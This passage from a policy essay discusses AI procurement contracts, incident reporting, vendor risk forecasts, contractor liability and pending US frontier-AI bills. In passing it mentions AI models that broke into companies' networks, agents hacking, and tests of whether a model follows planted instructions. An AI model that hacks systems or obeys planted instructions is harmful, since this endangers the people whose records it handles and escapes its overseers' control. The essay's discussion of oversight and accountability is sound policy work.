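The contract must also define an incident. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a narrow reading of that term could leave out cybersecurity breaches and would defeat the purpose of closing the information gap between companies and governments. A definition such as "any access to a record that no caseworker requested" would leave less room for argument.

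State proposals in the US also shifted from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, Tam writes in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The incident reports go to state officials, so the agency should require its vendor to send it copies of any reports about the model it uses, along with the notices that GSA's clause requires.

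### Forecasts that vendors write about their own products

The risk forecasts in the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements are meant to give warning before any harm occurs. According to The Intercept, the contracts' rationale for the forecasts is that the labs have forecasting experience and a clear view of the next wave of models, which could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She says the labs have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have emphasized risks that benefit them, such as an AI arms race. She also doubts that companies whose models broke into other companies' networks are fit to design the safeguards, and would rely on independent assessments.

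The case for asking developers about risks is that only they see a model during training, often months before outsiders can test it. The public also learned of many of the break-ins Khlaaf mentions from the companies themselves. But a vendor can know the most about a danger and still gain by playing it down. It can use a forecast of an arms race to sell AI to the military, but it has no such reason to predict that its next model will leak classified documents.

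The Pentagon could get vendors to forecast more honestly by asking for some forecasts that it can check. A vendor might state the chance that its next model will follow planted instructions in more than 1 percent of tests, and an independent evaluator could find out within months. Disasters are too rare to score this way. The Pentagon could also ask each company about its rivals' models. Rivals may exaggerate, but if three of them mention a danger that a company left out of its own forecast, that danger deserves a closer look.

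Liability gives vendors a reason to keep their risk forecasts vague, because a written forecast can show that the vendor knew of a danger. Keeping the forecasts out of court would make them franker, but would deprive victims of some of their best evidence.

### When the government asks for fewer limits

Responsibility for harm also depends on who chose the safeguards. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through people's choices about a system's objective, training, deployment, instructions and later monitoring, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. If a government buyer demands a model that rarely refuses, it makes some of the training and deployment choices the developer would otherwise make, and should accept more of the blame.

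US law already protects some contractors in this position. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a drowned Marine helicopter pilot sued over an escape hatch that opened outward, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose risks. A vendor that warned the Pentagon in writing about a model with few refusals could try to use this defense, although a court might decide that "minimal refusal rates" is too vague to be a precise specification.

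The victims may then have nobody to sue, because federal law bars many claims against the government over policy choices and combat. Pending legislation could leave the same gap. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would put more responsibility on the military by requiring a clear chain of command for lethal strikes that use AI, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). It would also let defense personnel report misuse and safety violations anonymously.

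The benefits agency could face a small version of this problem if the vendor's system refused to export more than 100 files at once and the agency wanted to lift the limit because it slowed audits. The contract should require a signed order from the agency, a written warning from the vendor, and a test before and after the change. The agency would then pay for harm the limit would have prevented, and the vendor would remain liable for everything else. The signature also means a named official has to read the warning.

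### What Congress may change

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals on frontier AI safety or liability. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts say US law may not cover AI agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). In September, AI company leaders signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

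Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, the strongest of the three main frontier AI bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors also promise incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent organizations to evaluate models.

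Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result (Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A lab could still favor evaluators known for leniency, which is harder to do with government staff. The government could block a model only if it risked causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the risk of a $200 million breach of benefit records would not qualify.

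The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, warned that the risk evaluations and third-party audits in the proposal depend on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, an evaluator inside a company can still check whether the company is following its own safety procedures, which an outside buyer usually cannot do.

Several other proposals deal mainly with liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, would make developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents if they knew or should have known of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). It would also cover those who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, which could include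 an integrator. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The RISE Act, a 2025 proposal by Senator Cynthia Lummis, instead offered developers limited liability in exchange for disclosure (VentureBeat).

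Third-party lawsuits would matter to the benefits agency because the contract's cap does not apply to them. If claimants had a 60 percent chance of recovering the full $200 million from the vendor after a breach, the monitoring team would save the vendor an expected $1.2 million a year, so the vendor would hire the team regardless of the contract's cap. A disclosure law like the RISE Act could give the agency more information about the model, but if it limited third-party claims, the vendor would have less reason to be careful.

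Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted new rules, and the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months. If it passed in spring 2027, they would begin in autumn 2028. By then the benefits agency would be more than a year into its three years of service, if the build finished by mid-2027. The agency should therefore write its own inspection and reporting terms now. The contract can also allow a federal evaluator's report, once one exists, to replace the agency's inspection of the same precautions, and reduce the fee by whatever the vendor saves.
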